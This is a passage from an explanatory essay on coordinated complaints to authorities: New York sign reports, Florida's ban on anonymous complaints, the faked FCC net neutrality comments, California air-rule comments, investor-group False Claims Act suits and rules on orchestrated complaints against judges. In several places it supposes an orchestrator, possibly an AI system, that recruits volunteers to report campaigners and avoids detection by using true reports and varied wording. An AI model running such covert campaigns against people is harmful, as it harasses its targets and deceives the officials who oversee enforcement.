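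The law also waived department penalties imposed since 28 December 2017 for unpermitted work on signs of up to 150 square feet and 1,200 pounds. Owners with unpaid tribunal judgments could settle them at a discount if they corrected the sign, and those who had missed a hearing also had to admit liability. Owners who had already paid could get technical help and 75 percent off permit fees.

A 17-member task force was to investigate, among other things, whether "predatory practices" had contributed to the concentrations of violations. The law reserved one seat for a licensed sign hanger, a member of the trade under suspicion. In December 2020 the task force reported and recommended action against abuse of 311, but Brooklyn Paper's account of the report still refers to the complainants only as "anonymous tipsters".

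The halt worked well as a defence against an unknown caller in one respect, because a complaint about most existing signs could still prompt an inspection but could no longer lead to a fine. However, the city also stopped penalising qualifying signs that nobody had reported out of malice. The safety exception reduces this problem but does not remove it, because permits are meant to catch badly fixed signs before the danger is imminent.

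The New York City Council extended the halt in 2021 and 2023, and its *Local Law 15 of 2026* lengthened it from the original two years to nine. According to the New York City Department of Buildings' *Accessory Sign Education & Outreach*, the halt now runs until 8 February 2028 and covers signs that existed by 9 February 2025. Those signs are still illegal if they lack a permit. Shops that have opened since February 2025 get no protection, so a caller could still use the rule against their owners.

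Bklyner reports that New York had an earlier moratorium from 2003 to 2006, after a similar surge in citations for awnings. When it lapsed, Mayor Michael Bloomberg's administration replaced several violations with a single one for work without a permit. Many owners still had no permits, and a little over a decade later the complaints came back. An amnesty permanently removes the threat of such complaints only if owners use the time to comply or the city changes the rule.

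The task force had proposed a narrower change, giving owners six months to fix a sign before any fine. The rule would stay in force, and the target of a hostile report could avoid the penalty by complying, but would still have to pay for an architect and a new sign. Inspectors must also return after a warning, and New York has a poor record of follow-up visits. Since 2021 the department has given some owners of small homes 60 days to correct a violation. By February 2024 it had applied this to 9,167 confirmed complaints, and in 60 percent of them no inspector had tried to return.

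Suspending a rule also works only when the hostile reports all concern that rule. An orchestrator pursuing thirty campaigners could report one for a sign, another for a late filing and another for an unlicensed fence, and no council would suspend every regulation that the thirty had broken. There were also many shopkeepers, they held rallies, and everyone could see their bare shopfronts. Thirty scattered people reported for different violations might never discover that their cases were connected.

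### Enforcement that still depends on complaints

Signs are a small part of what the department enforces, and it relies on complaints for most of the rest too. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit of the New York City Department of Buildings’ Enforcement* examined one- and two-family homes in 2022 and 2023. The department received 74,035 complaints about these homes and attempted 71,954 inspections. The department named no other way of checking whether existing homes complied with the building code, though it later said that some complaints came from other agencies, construction professionals and its own inspectors. The auditors concluded that the department could tell which districts had the most complaints but not which had the most violations.

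Housing advocates had alleged that developers were reporting homeowners who could not afford repairs or fines, in the hope of buying their homes. The auditors could not confirm this or rule it out, because most complaints were anonymous and the department could not tell whether they came from developers or neighbours. They recommended that the department look for ways to track the sources of complaints. The department disagreed, citing the anonymity of 311 calls. It said that it had asked 311 about such tracking but that the technology was not available to it.

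Seven of the ten districts with the most small homes owing $20,000 or more in penalties had median household incomes below the city's. This does not show that anyone targeted those districts, and the department pointed out that the one at the top of the list has more small homes than almost any other. Missed hearings account for 21 percent of the violations but 63 percent of the $38.3 million in penalties. The standard penalty for an illegally created apartment is $15,000, but an owner who misses the hearing owes $25,000, before any daily penalties. The same true report therefore does far more harm to an owner who misses a letter or cannot take a day off work, and an orchestrator could choose such owners as targets.

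Current proposals in New York deal with a different abuse. The Real Deal's *Council bill would shield "harassed" properties from 311 complaints* (2026) describes a bill that Councilwoman Joann Ariola introduced in June 2026. It would stop 311 from passing on certain repeated anonymous complaints after three in six months that inspectors could not confirm or that described nothing illegal. Emergencies would be exempt. The bill would help an owner whom inspectors have visited fifteen times without finding a violation, but it would offer no protection if every complaint were true.

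### Florida's ban on anonymous complaints

Since 1 July 2021, Florida has barred county and city inspectors from opening an investigation because of an anonymous complaint about a local code or ordinance. The person complaining must first give a name and address, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *House of Representatives Staff Final Bill Analysis* (2021). Inspectors may still act on an anonymous complaint if they have reason to believe there is an imminent threat to public health, safety or welfare, or that habitat or sensitive resources face imminent destruction. They may also pursue violations they notice themselves. According to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2021), the law does not cover the state building code, so it might not have applied to a dispute like New York's.

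A complainant's name and address normally become public records, which the target can request. An earlier version of the House bill made an exception for people who feared retaliation, but the final law has none. A tenant who reports a landlord has no protection comparable to that of Florida's code enforcement officers. The state already kept their home addresses secret because the legislature had found that disclosing officers' personal details led to threats and violence.

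Complaints fell in some places. The Sarasota News Leader (2022) reported that requests to Sarasota County's code enforcement staff dropped 39 percent, from 3,880 in the year before the law to 2,361 in the year after. Two years after the change, Escambia County officials put their decline at about 25 percent, while Pensacola officials had seen no noticeable drop, according to Scenic Florida's *WEAR News ABC 3*. These figures only compare complaints before and after the law, and the earlier year in Sarasota fell during the pandemic, so the law may not explain the whole decline. The figures also don't show how much of the decline was in malicious complaints and how much was in honest ones that people were now afraid to make.

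The law probably deters a frightened tenant more than it deters someone orchestrating complaints, who can invent a name and address. Miami-Dade County tries to prevent false identities by asking complainants to verify who they are, for instance with photo ID, according to *Honey, Those Neighbors Are At It Again! Call Code Enforcement!*, an article by the law firm Becker.

Requiring names gives an investigator something to check. An invented sender adds a false statement to an otherwise true report, and anyone who visits the address can discover it. If the orchestrator used a real resident's name, the visit would not expose the deception, but talking to the resident would. A volunteer recruited by the orchestrator would pass both checks and could also show photo identification.

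## Fake public comments: the FCC in 2017 and California air rules in 2025

Contacting the person named on a complaint can expose an invented sender. American investigators have used the same check on a much larger scale for public comments on proposed regulations. A federal agency planning a new rule must usually publish the proposal, let anyone comment and consider the comments. Unlike the complaints, these comments don't accuse anyone or lead to fines. But an agency that receives thousands of them can mistake one organiser's work for widespread public concern, just as an office that receives thirty complaints about signs can. Public comments also provide some of the best documented cases in which officials traced a huge number of apparent senders to a few organisers.

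### Twenty-two million comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, proposed repealing its net neutrality rules. These rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging them for priority. The FCC received more than 22 million comments and repealed the rules that December. In 2021 the New York Attorney General, Letitia James, announced that 18 million of the comments were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

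Two sources produced about 90 percent of the fakes. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced more than 8.5 million, which favoured repeal and used real people's names. About 7.7 million apparently came from one college student in California, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. These were probably the comments that BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* had linked to a disposable email service in 2019. Those nearly eight million comments were identical and favoured keeping the rules, and many gave street addresses that do not exist.

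The industry campaign's organisers paid lead generators, firms that collect and sell people's contact details, to recruit real commenters with advertisements and prizes. Nearly all of these firms made up the responses instead, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Fluent was responsible for about 4.8 million comments, and LCX and Lead ID each fabricated responses for 1.5 million people. Six firms agreed to pay about $5 million in settlements in 2021 and 2023, or roughly 60 cents for each of the industry's fake comments. Several of the firms had also faked comments or letters in other campaigns.

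### How investigators traced the comments

The first warning came in May 2017, when dozens of Americans said they had not written the comments published under their names. Some had never heard of net neutrality. Their comments all had the same wording. Anyone could discover this without legal powers, because the FCC publishes comments with names and addresses. The data scientist Jeff Kao later used software that groups similar texts and found 1.3 million comments that were variations on a single template.

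Investigators needed the FCC's logs to find out who had delivered the comments. Organisations could send comments straight from their own software through an interface called an API, using a key that works much like a password. The logs recorded when somebody used each key and from which network address, but not the comment's text or the name on it. Gizmodo therefore compared the times in the logs with the times on the published comments. It searched for comments filed in the names of people who said they had been impersonated. Every one it found had reached the FCC while the company CQ Roll Call was uploading comments. In most cases, the logged and published times differed by a fraction of a second.

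The matching times are weaker evidence than they seem. CQ had told the FCC it wanted to deliver about 250,000 comments a day, or almost three per second. At that rate, an unrelated comment would arrive within a tenth of a second of a CQ comment about 44 percent of the time by chance, and within two seconds almost always. The match is convincing mainly because the comments also shared their wording, which Gizmodo traced to a nonprofit called the Center for Individual Freedom. Running the same check on comments with different wording would have shown how often the times match by chance. The logs also cannot show who forged a comment, since CQ delivered comments for clients and said it filtered out questionable ones.

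In December 2017 the FCC refused to give the logs to the New York attorney general's office, arguing that a state could not investigate a federal rulemaking and that releasing the records would invade commenters' privacy. The office obtained them anyway, probably from the FCC's inspector general. Reporters had to sue for them under the Freedom of Information Act.

One of those lawsuits sought the network addresses and browser details behind the comments. Browser details can help to distinguish people who share a connection. Judge Schofield's (2020) opinion in *The New York Times Company v. The Federal Communications Commission* cites research that found more than 75,000 comments arriving in the same second on nine occasions. Schofield ordered the FCC to release the data because the evidence of fraud was substantial and the public had a strong interest in knowing whether the comment process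 had worked. She called the question of how much privacy was at stake "extremely close". The FCC had warned commenters that their names and addresses would be public, so an office that promises its complainants confidentiality would have a better argument for refusing. The FCC dropped its appeal in September 2020, according to Blutstein (2020) in *FOIA News*. That was more than three years after the newspaper's first request and nearly three years after the repeal.

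An enforcement body that suspects many reports came from a common source can read its own logs without going to court. But outsiders, including the people who were reported, would face the same obstacles the journalists did.

The FCC also accepted spreadsheets of comments through a bulk-upload account, which recorded the uploader's email address. A court ordered the release of those addresses in 2018 but let the FCC withhold the server logs showing when each file arrived, according to a case summary by the U.S. Department of Justice (2018). BuzzFeed News found that one address, belonging to the consultancy Media Bridge, had uploaded 1.9 million comments. BuzzFeed News also checked large samples of the commenters' email addresses against a website that lists data breaches, and 94 percent of those sampled from Media Bridge's batch had appeared in a single breach.

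Media Bridge denied any fraud and replied that a high match rate was a sign of validity, since most Americans appear in breached databases. This objection would be reasonable if the 94 percent were the only evidence, but no other major uploader's comments overlapped with that breach by more than 50 percent. In a spot check of 100 of Media Bridge's comments, the names and street addresses also closely matched the stolen records, and one address had the same underscores in place of spaces. A shared oddity like this is strong evidence of copying, just as a shared wrong answer is on an exam.

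Most of the remaining 6 percent had a different source. In 2016, about 100,000 people supposedly commented on an FCC proposal about cable boxes. A year later, 99.9 percent of those names and addresses turned up in Media Bridge's uploads on net neutrality. A real campaign could not expect almost everyone on its list to sign again.

The attorney general's office later confirmed both findings, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*. An advertising company, which the outlet identified as LCX, had copied about 1.4 million identities from the stolen records and about 100,000 from the earlier proceeding.

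The attorney general's office needed subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence, to find out who had paid the uploaders. In October 2018 it subpoenaed 14 organisations, according to BuzzFeed News' *14 Groups Have Been Subpoenaed Over The Millions Of Anti-Net Neutrality Comments*. Most had opposed net neutrality, but some were well-known supporters, such as Free Press and Demand Progress. At the time, the office estimated that up to 9.53 million comments had used real people's identities.

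The investigators could then follow the chain of hiring from the other end, starting with the industry group Broadband for America. It had hired a political consultancy, which hired a second company, which hired LCX. At each step, the client had less contact with the supposed commenters and relied more on a contractor's assurance that they had agreed. The investigators also checked the firms' consent records and found that LCX had fabricated all or nearly all of its records in at least three other campaigns.

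BuzzFeed News had already found signs of this in one such campaign, in which LCX gathered letters to Texas lawmakers. According to LCX's data, Texans were as likely to sign at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m. All 11 signatories from the small town of Keene had network addresses belonging to a Major League Baseball company based in New York. The nonprofit behind the letters gave journalists this data when they asked, without a subpoena.

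According to Fortune (2021), internal documents that the attorney general's office obtained showed that the industry campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The office found no evidence that the broadband companies behind the campaign knew directly of the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law. The contractors who forged the names did pay penalties.

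### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The second case is smaller, and investigators have made much less progress on it. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on rules to discourage the sale of gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments against them, although its agenda items usually attract fewer than ten. The board rejected the rules seven to five.

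Public records later confirmed that the comments had come through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a 2026 Los Angeles Times story, identifies the organiser as Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant. Nobody had to trace Klink, because he had taken credit for the campaign in a sponsored article in a trade magazine. He did not answer questions about who had paid for it. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules.

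Agency staff had become suspicious for several reasons. According to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, many messages under different names had come from the same CiviClick email address. One thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency itself had written. Staff asked 172 of the named senders whether they knew about the comments. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent a comment and three said they knew nothing about it.

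The agency said it could not draw a definitive conclusion from so few replies. Even if the five people who replied had been a random sample of all the senders, the share who knew nothing about the comments could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. They were not a random sample, because people choose whether to reply. Someone whose name an organiser had misused might reply angrily or delete the agency's message as spam. The 3 percent response rate is a little suspicious, since all of these people had supposedly written to the agency themselves, but an unexpected message from a government cybersecurity team can easily look like a scam.

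CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has denied using AI in this campaign, though the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. He had earlier told the trade magazine that the company contacted more than half a million people from its database. If each message came from a different person, about one in 25 of those contacted responded, which is possible for an aggressive campaign. The comments could therefore be mostly genuine, mostly forged or a mixture. CiviClick's records of who clicked on what, and when, could probably show which, but the agency has not published them.

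California Environmental Voters and other supporters of the rules asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. By mid-March 2026, neither had opened a formal investigation. The agency was considering a more thorough check of the comments and a secure portal for future ones.

The comments' effect on the vote is also uncertain. People inside the agency thought the comments almost certainly influenced it, and Klink boasted that they made "a massive difference". But by his count almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

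### Looking for AI in the comments

The South Coast case has increased fears that AI-written comments will overwhelm regulators. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* describes a direct test. The institute took all 144 comments from two FCC proceedings with docket numbers from 2025, one about replacing old telephone networks and the other about satellite rules. It ran them through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classified 131 of them (91 percent) as fully human and only two as fully AI-generated. The other 11 showed traces of AI. In one of these, a satellite company's filing, the sections on the company's own concerns scored as human, while several more routine ones scored as AI. (The institute's post about all this notes that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote it.)

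These proceedings were technical and attracted mainly companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, which seldom need to hide who they are. The institute acknowledges that floods of AI-written comments are more likely in proceedings that attract mass campaigns, and that detectors both miss AI text and flag human text by mistake. The result therefore does not rule out heavy use of AI in campaigns like the one in California.

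Detecting AI text would not reveal a common origin either. Organisers faked 18 million comments in 2017 without modern language models, and the AI-text detector Pangram would presumably have classified many of them as human, since a person wrote the template. Conversely, a thousand residents might each ask a chatbot to help with a comment they fully meant.

### If every sender had agreed

Both inquiries looked for comments that the people named on them had not sent. Investigating would have been much harder if all the named senders had agreed to sign and everything in the comments had been true. In the FCC's case, nobody would have complained about impersonation in May 2017, and the investigation might never have happened. With the thirty campaigners, the first warning would have to come from the targets, who may not know that anyone else has been reported.

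Asking the named senders whether they had written would be useless, because all of them would say yes. The South Coast staff would have received five confirmations out of five and might well have stopped there. They could have learned more by asking who suggested writing, who drafted the text and whether anyone offered payment. A volunteer with nothing to hide might answer honestly, but a frightened complainant might take the questions as a threat.

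The logs would still show that one account had uploaded 1.9 million comments. But Fight for the Future (2018), a campaign group that supported net neutrality, used the same bulk-upload feature to send what it describes as real comments from real people. A shared account therefore shows only that someone submitted the comments together, as open campaigns also do. Even this evidence exists only because the organisers had so many comments to submit. If thirty volunteers each filed one complaint from their own phone, the log would contain thirty unrelated entries.

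The clues that came from forgery would disappear, including the match with stolen data and the signatures at three in the morning. Repeated names would still help somewhat. If many of the same people complain about signs one year and charity accounts the next, they may well share an organiser's mailing list. An orchestrator could avoid this by using each volunteer only once, though that would be impractical for a campaign that needs a million names. Finding thirty willing people is fairly easy, but finding a million is slow and expensive, which is presumably why the lead generators cheated.

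Even if every comment had been genuine, contracts, payments and internal messages would still show who arranged them. The document about giving the chairman "cover" would have meant the same thing if all 8.5 million people had really agreed. But the attorney general's office obtained its evidence while investigating possible crimes such as impersonation. Without any false names, it is unclear what offence could have justified the subpoenas, since recruiting willing people to comment is ordinary advocacy. The evidence that remains most useful when every report is true may therefore be the hardest for an investigator to demand. If an AI system did its own recruiting, there might be no consultancy to subpoena, and the investigator would need the system's messages to the volunteers or the records of the company running it.

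## Eleven fraud suits from one investor group in the United States

The investigators who traced the fake comments needed subpoenas to find out who had hired whom. The US Department of Justice could more easily trace eleven lawsuits to one group of investors, which brought them in 2016 and 2017 through separate companies. By law, the department received a copy of every suit, and the group's own lawyer had described how the companies were connected. The common origin was hardly in dispute, and the courts instead had to decide what the department could do about the suits.

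### Suing on the government's behalf

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, after military contractors billed the federal government for worthless or nonexistent goods. The Act lets a private person, known as a relator, sue anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money. A losing defendant owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. According to the law firm Goodwin (2023), the relator receives 25 to 30 percent of the recovery if the government stays out of the case, and generally 15 to 25 percent if it joins, as well as legal fees.

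The relator files the complaint under seal, which keeps it secret from the defendant, and gives the government a copy along with nearly all the important evidence. The government has 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over the suit, though a court can extend the deadline. If the government declines, the relator can carry on alone, but the government may still step in later for good cause. It may also dismiss the suit over the relator's objection if the relator has been notified and given the chance of a hearing.

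If the government does not step into the case, a relator can demand documents, question witnesses and negotiate a settlement, far more than someone who reports a shop sign can do.

### One group, many names

According to the appeals judge Hamilton (2020) in *United States ex rel. CIMZNHCA, LLC v. UCB, Inc*, six individual investors, acting through four firms, owned Venari Partners, which did business as the National Health Care Analysis Group. Venari formed eleven companies, each to bring a single suit. At least four of the suits also had an individual relator at first. The eleven suits named 38 defendants, mainly drug makers and their contractors, in seven federal court districts.

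All eleven suits made essentially the same accusation, that drug companies had sent nurses to teach patients how to use their medicines and had helped doctors with insurance paperwork. The group argued that these free services were illegal kickbacks to doctors for prescribing the drugs. It also alleged that some of the nurses were undercover sales representatives. Under American law, a bill to a federal health programme counts as a false claim if it results from a kickback.

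Unlike the orchestrator in the example of the thirty campaigners, the group wanted a share of the recoveries, and nothing suggests that it wished to harm these companies for any other reason. No one had confirmed the violations, and much of the dispute was about whether the free services were illegal.

### What the department found and what the group disclosed

The department made its main discovery by reading the complaints side by side. The Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion to Dismiss Relator's Second Amended Complaint* (2018), filed in the suit against Bayer, quotes six of the other complaints. All six contain a sentence that begins "This value proposition was a powerful tool in the hands of" and then names a different company's sales staff in each complaint. Another passage, about shifting costs from doctors to the drug maker, is identical in three complaints except for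 the company's name.

The matching passages raised doubts about the accusations themselves because they purported to describe what particular salespeople had told doctors. Matching wording may only mean that several people used the same template, but if a witness from each company had supplied these details, the wording would probably have varied more. The copying does not prove that any of the allegations were false, since rival companies may use similar sales pitches, but it makes it harder to tell which allegations had evidence behind them.

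The department could make this comparison early because it received every complaint while the suits were still secret. A judge or defendant in one district would not normally have seen the sealed complaints in the other six. An orchestrator that splits its reports among a dozen offices relies on the same separation. The Act removes that separation by requiring every relator to send a copy of the complaint to the federal government.

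The department learned much of the rest from the group. The group's lawyer, Marc Mukasey, described the corporate structure in an email. One of the investors, John Mininno, had explained the business model to *Wired* magazine in March 2016, shortly before the first suit. Mininno called the government's release of Medicare billing data "a massive business opportunity" and described searching a database of online résumés for possible informants. In two Texas cases, the group's companies met federal prosecutors before suing (Elrod 2021, *United States ex rel. Health Choice Alliance v. Eli Lilly*).

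The company names also did little to hide the connection. NHCA-TEV, which sued Teva, and CIMZNHCA, which sued over the drug Cimzia, both had the group's initials in their names. Investors often create a separate company for each venture, so the group may not have been trying to make the eleven suits look unrelated.

The group was less open with its witnesses. According to transcripts attached to the department's motion, interviewers told current and former drug company employees that they were conducting a "research study" and had no bias about the industry. They offered to pay the employees, but did not mention that lawyers would use the answers to sue the employees' own companies, or that the complaints would name the employees as witnesses. The department did not explain in its motion how it got the transcripts, but the group probably supplied them, since relators must disclose their evidence.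 On appeal, the group's lawyers denied that its interviewing methods were improper.

A court can dismiss a suit because witnesses were deceived, even if their answers were accurate. The department cited a 2017 Massachusetts decision in which a judge found that another relator's lawyer had used a fictitious research study to get details for a complaint. The judge struck out those details as a punishment and dismissed the complaint. The department did not ask for the same penalty against the investor group and relied on other grounds.

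### Why the department wanted the suits dismissed

The department argued that the allegations lacked factual and legal support, that the suits would cost too much, and that they would harm the public interest. It reached its view of the allegations after reviewing tens of thousands of documents, interviewing witnesses including doctors who prescribed the drugs, and consulting specialists at the health department.

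By then, lawyers in the department's fraud section had spent more than 1,500 hours on the eleven suits, an average of about 136 hours each. That figure excludes the time of local prosecutors, investigators and auditors. The department also expected large costs even if the relators ran the cases themselves, because it would have to supply documents and prepare officials to testify. The Bayer suit concerned nearly 500,000 Medicare prescriptions by more than 10,000 doctors, and the Eli Lilly suit concerned more than 32 million prescriptions.

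The public interest argument was that patients benefit from being taught how to inject or store a medicine after a doctor has prescribed it. Federal health programmes spend vast sums on these drugs and have an interest in patients using them properly. The department feared that the suits would discourage this teaching, which it considered useful and, in this form, probably legal.

These arguments would apply equally to a suit from a relator unconnected to the group. The common origin mattered indirectly, because one group's decision to sue a whole industry increased the cost. The common origin also let the department investigate the eleven suits together, which saved work but led to its only defeat.

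### The judge who refused

In April 2019 Staci Yandle, a federal judge in southern Illinois, refused to dismiss the suit against UCB, the maker of Cimzia. *Court Defends “Professional” Relator Against Government Overreach* (2019), an article by Berger Montague, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, summarises the decision. Yandle found that the department had reviewed the group's suits as a whole without properly investigating this one. The only material it had reviewed from the relator in this case was the complaint and the initial evidence.

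Yandle was also troubled by how much of the department's argument criticised the group's business model. When she asked whether disapproval of a relator was a valid reason to dismiss a suit, the government's lawyer said it was. She concluded that hostility to the relator was the real motive and that the dismissal would be arbitrary.

Her first objection is a good one, because proving that eleven accusations came from one group does not establish whether any of them is true, and the UCB suit could have had better evidence than the others. But the group made almost the same accusation in every suit, so if free nurse visits of this kind were legal, that would be a strong reason to drop all eleven. Investigating each company afresh would have added little on that point.

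### What the higher courts required

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed Yandle's decision in August 2020. Hamilton concluded that the government did not have to estimate the costs and benefits of each suit in dollars. Under the ordinary rules, a plaintiff can drop a case without a good reason until the defendant answers the complaint or asks for summary judgment. Hamilton treated the government as having joined the suit, which gave it the same right. The relator was still entitled to a hearing, but it had no legal argument that could have saved the suit.

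Hamilton did accept that officials may not drop a case in a way that violates the Constitution, for example out of prejudice, or commit a fraud on the court. He contrasted this case with an extreme hypothetical in which the government abandons strong claims just before trial only to protect a senior official's business interests. A third judge on the panel, Scudder, agreed with the result but preferred a narrower ruling, because the department's reasons were good enough even under the stricter test that the group favoured.

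Under that test, the government must identify a valid purpose and show that dismissal is rationally related to it. The relator can then try to show that the dismissal is fraudulent, arbitrary or illegal. In 2021 another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, assumed that this test applied and still upheld the dismissal of the suits against Eli Lilly and Bayer. Judge Elrod accepted the department's arguments about cost and about the benefits to patients.

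None of the eleven suits survived. According to Elrod's account, the government's motions ended six, including the UCB suit, which ended after the appeal. The relators and the government agreed to end four others, one of them months before the government filed its motions. A court dismissed the remaining suit, against Biogen, because the complaint did not state a valid claim. The group had not opposed the motion to dismiss it.

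The Supreme Court settled the standard for dismissal in *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources, Inc.* (2023), a case unrelated to the group. The government may seek dismissal whenever it has joined a suit, even if it first declined to join. A judge must consider the relator's interests, including the resources the relator has already committed. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the government's motions will succeed "in all but the most exceptional cases", as quoted by SCOTUSblog. If the government reasonably argues that a suit would cost more than it is worth, the judge should dismiss it, even if the relator makes a credible case to the contrary.

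### Whether common origin alone would have been enough

No court ruled that the department could dismiss the suits just because one group had arranged them all. The department's lawyer in Illinois came closest to claiming such a power, and Yandle rejected the idea. Elrod avoided the question by finding that the group's corporate structure "played no part" in the government's reasons. That finding is slightly generous to the department, which had listed the group's investigative methods among its four concerns during earlier talks and had begun its motion by calling the relator a professional. But the department's other reasons were enough for it to win.

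Early in a suit, Hamilton's reasoning would probably let the department act on common origin alone, since a plaintiff at that stage needs no good reason to withdraw. Later in the suit, the department would need a reasonable argument under *Polansky* that continuing was not worthwhile. Common origin could support that argument if, for example, many suits from one source were taking up investigators' time. The argument would be weaker if the source had filed a single well-supported suit that cost little to pursue.

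A decision from November 2026 makes it even less likely that the common origin was decisive. Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, upheld the dismissal of a suit by Brook Jackson, who had worked for about two weeks at a company running trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. Jackson reported concerns about the trials to the Food and Drug Administration, and the company fired her the same day. The government first declined to join her suit, then stepped in to end it, arguing that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would be expensive to litigate. It had used nearly the same arguments against the investor group. Since they also succeeded against one former employee, the eleven suits might well have failed even if eleven unrelated people had filed them.

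### The case for professional relators

As with the complaints about shop signs, a selfish motive does not make a relator's claim false. The Act offers money because people who know about fraud might otherwise keep quiet. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, criticised this incentive in the Fifth Circuit case, but Elrod answered that policy objections did not change what the statute meant.

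Outsiders can also find fraud that no insider has reported. In ICD10monitor's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Government Dismissal of Cases Brought by Corporate Whistleblower*, the whistleblower lawyer Mary Inman gives the example of Integra Med Analytics, a data analysis firm. The firm examined Medicare bills from New York nursing homes, found that some reported unusually many patients in the most expensive categories of care, and used statistical models to rule out innocent explanations. After several years of investigation, the Justice Department joined the firm's suit in 2021. Inman says it had never before joined a case from such a firm. By joining, the department showed that it did not object to relators just for being companies with a financial interest.

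Inman instead thinks the investor group's suits failed because they relied mainly on the disputed interviews, and because their data analysis showed little more than that doctors had prescribed the defendants' drugs. Inman adds that the group accused much of an industry, while Integra singled out nursing homes with abnormal bills. Inman represents whistleblowers and has an interest in defending data-driven suits, but this explanation fits the department's criticism of the evidence.

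The Chamber has argued that most suits the government declines to join have no merit, pointing out that they produced less than $2.5 billion of the $59 billion recovered under the Act since 1986, according to Insurance Journal. That is about 4 percent, but the government tends to join the strongest cases, so the rest would recover less even if many were valid. Some declined suits did recover money, so the department also has a reason not to assume that every suit it declines is worthless.

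The department seldom uses its power to dismiss. In January 2018 Michael Granston, who ran its commercial fraud unit, told government lawyers to seek dismissal of more suits that lacked merit. Courts then granted 25 such motions in three years, according to Inman, compared with six in the previous two. Relators were bringing around 600 new cases a year, so even the higher rate was between one and two dismissals per hundred new cases.

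### Whose claim it is

The government can end these suits because the claims belong to it. The relator sues over money the government lost and receives a share only because Congress granted one. Opponents of the Act argue that the Constitution does not allow private people to exercise this much government power, even if the government can dismiss their suits.

In September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit rejected one version of this argument, in an opinion by Branch (2026). A lower court had struck down the relator provisions because the president does not appoint relators. The appeals court held that relators need no such appointment because they do not hold a continuing government position. Four other appeals courts had already reached the same result, according to Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh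 Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains that the court did not decide whether the Act gives relators power that belongs to the president, and sent that question back to the lower court. Other challenges are pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits.

As of December 2026, relators can still sue and the government can still dismiss their suits. A successful challenge would give the department even more control, because private people could only bring it information and ask it to sue.

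This control let the department drop even a valid case without proving that the relator had lied or broken any rule. Many enforcement bodies have some freedom to leave violations alone, but the consequences vary. If a buildings inspector ignores a true complaint about a loose sign, someone may get hurt. If the department dismisses a good fraud suit, the government may lose money, though it can usually keep the right to sue later. It did this in the Bayer suit by asking the court to bar only the relator from suing again.

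## Over 1,000 complaints against one judge, and rules for treating senders as a group

The Justice Department could drop the investor group's suits even if they were valid. American federal courts have a narrower power over complaints about judges. If somebody seems to be organising the senders, the courts can refuse further copies of a complaint, but they still have to rule on the allegations in the first ones. In the United Kingdom, public authorities can treat people who request information as a group if they appear to be working together. Both rules let officials act without finding the organiser.

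### The American rule

Under a 1980 law, anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge. The chief judge of the circuit, a region of the federal courts, reviews the complaint and may dismiss it, close it because the problem has been dealt with, or appoint a committee to investigate. After a dismissal, the complainant can ask the circuit's judicial council, a group of judges that oversees its courts, to review the decision.

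Rule 10 of the Judicial Conference of the United States' *Rules for Judicial-Conduct and Judicial-Disability Proceedings* covers two kinds of abuse. Under Rule 10(a), the judicial council can restrict further complaints from one person who keeps filing repetitive, harassing or frivolous ones, but must first let that person object in writing. Rule 10(b), headed "Orchestrated Complaints", applies when a court receives "many essentially identical complaints from different complainants" that appear to be part of an orchestrated campaign. The chief judge may then recommend that the council order the clerk to accept only a certain number and refuse the rest. The clerk must send a copy of the order to everyone whose complaint was refused.

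According to the official commentary, some circuits had received dozens or hundreds of nearly identical complaints about the same judges, often because people with a grievance had organised them over the internet. Restricting one complainant would not stop such a campaign. Processing every complaint would take a great deal of the court's time without helping to decide whether the judge had done anything wrong.

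### A thousand complaints in a week

In May 2024 Aileen Cannon, a federal judge in Florida, was presiding over the criminal case against former President Donald Trump about classified documents. Several people had already filed misconduct complaints about how she was handling it. From 16 May, the clerk received more than 1,000 complaints in under a week. On 22 May the Eleventh Circuit Judicial Council unanimously ordered the clerk, in *General Order 2024-J* (2024), to refuse those that repeated earlier ones.

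The council gave little explanation for its view that the complaints "appear to be part of an orchestrated campaign". It mentioned their number, the date they began arriving, and the similarity of their allegations to those in previous complaints. It did not name an organiser or cite a shared template, website or network address. The council also did not discuss the possibility that a thousand strangers who had read the same news about a famous case might send similar complaints in the same week.

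The council also applied the rule rather loosely. Rule 10(b) refers to "essentially identical" complaints, whereas the council found that these raised "substantially similar" allegations. People cannot get round the looser test by having a language model reword each complaint, but it also makes it easier to mistake ordinary public anger for a campaign.

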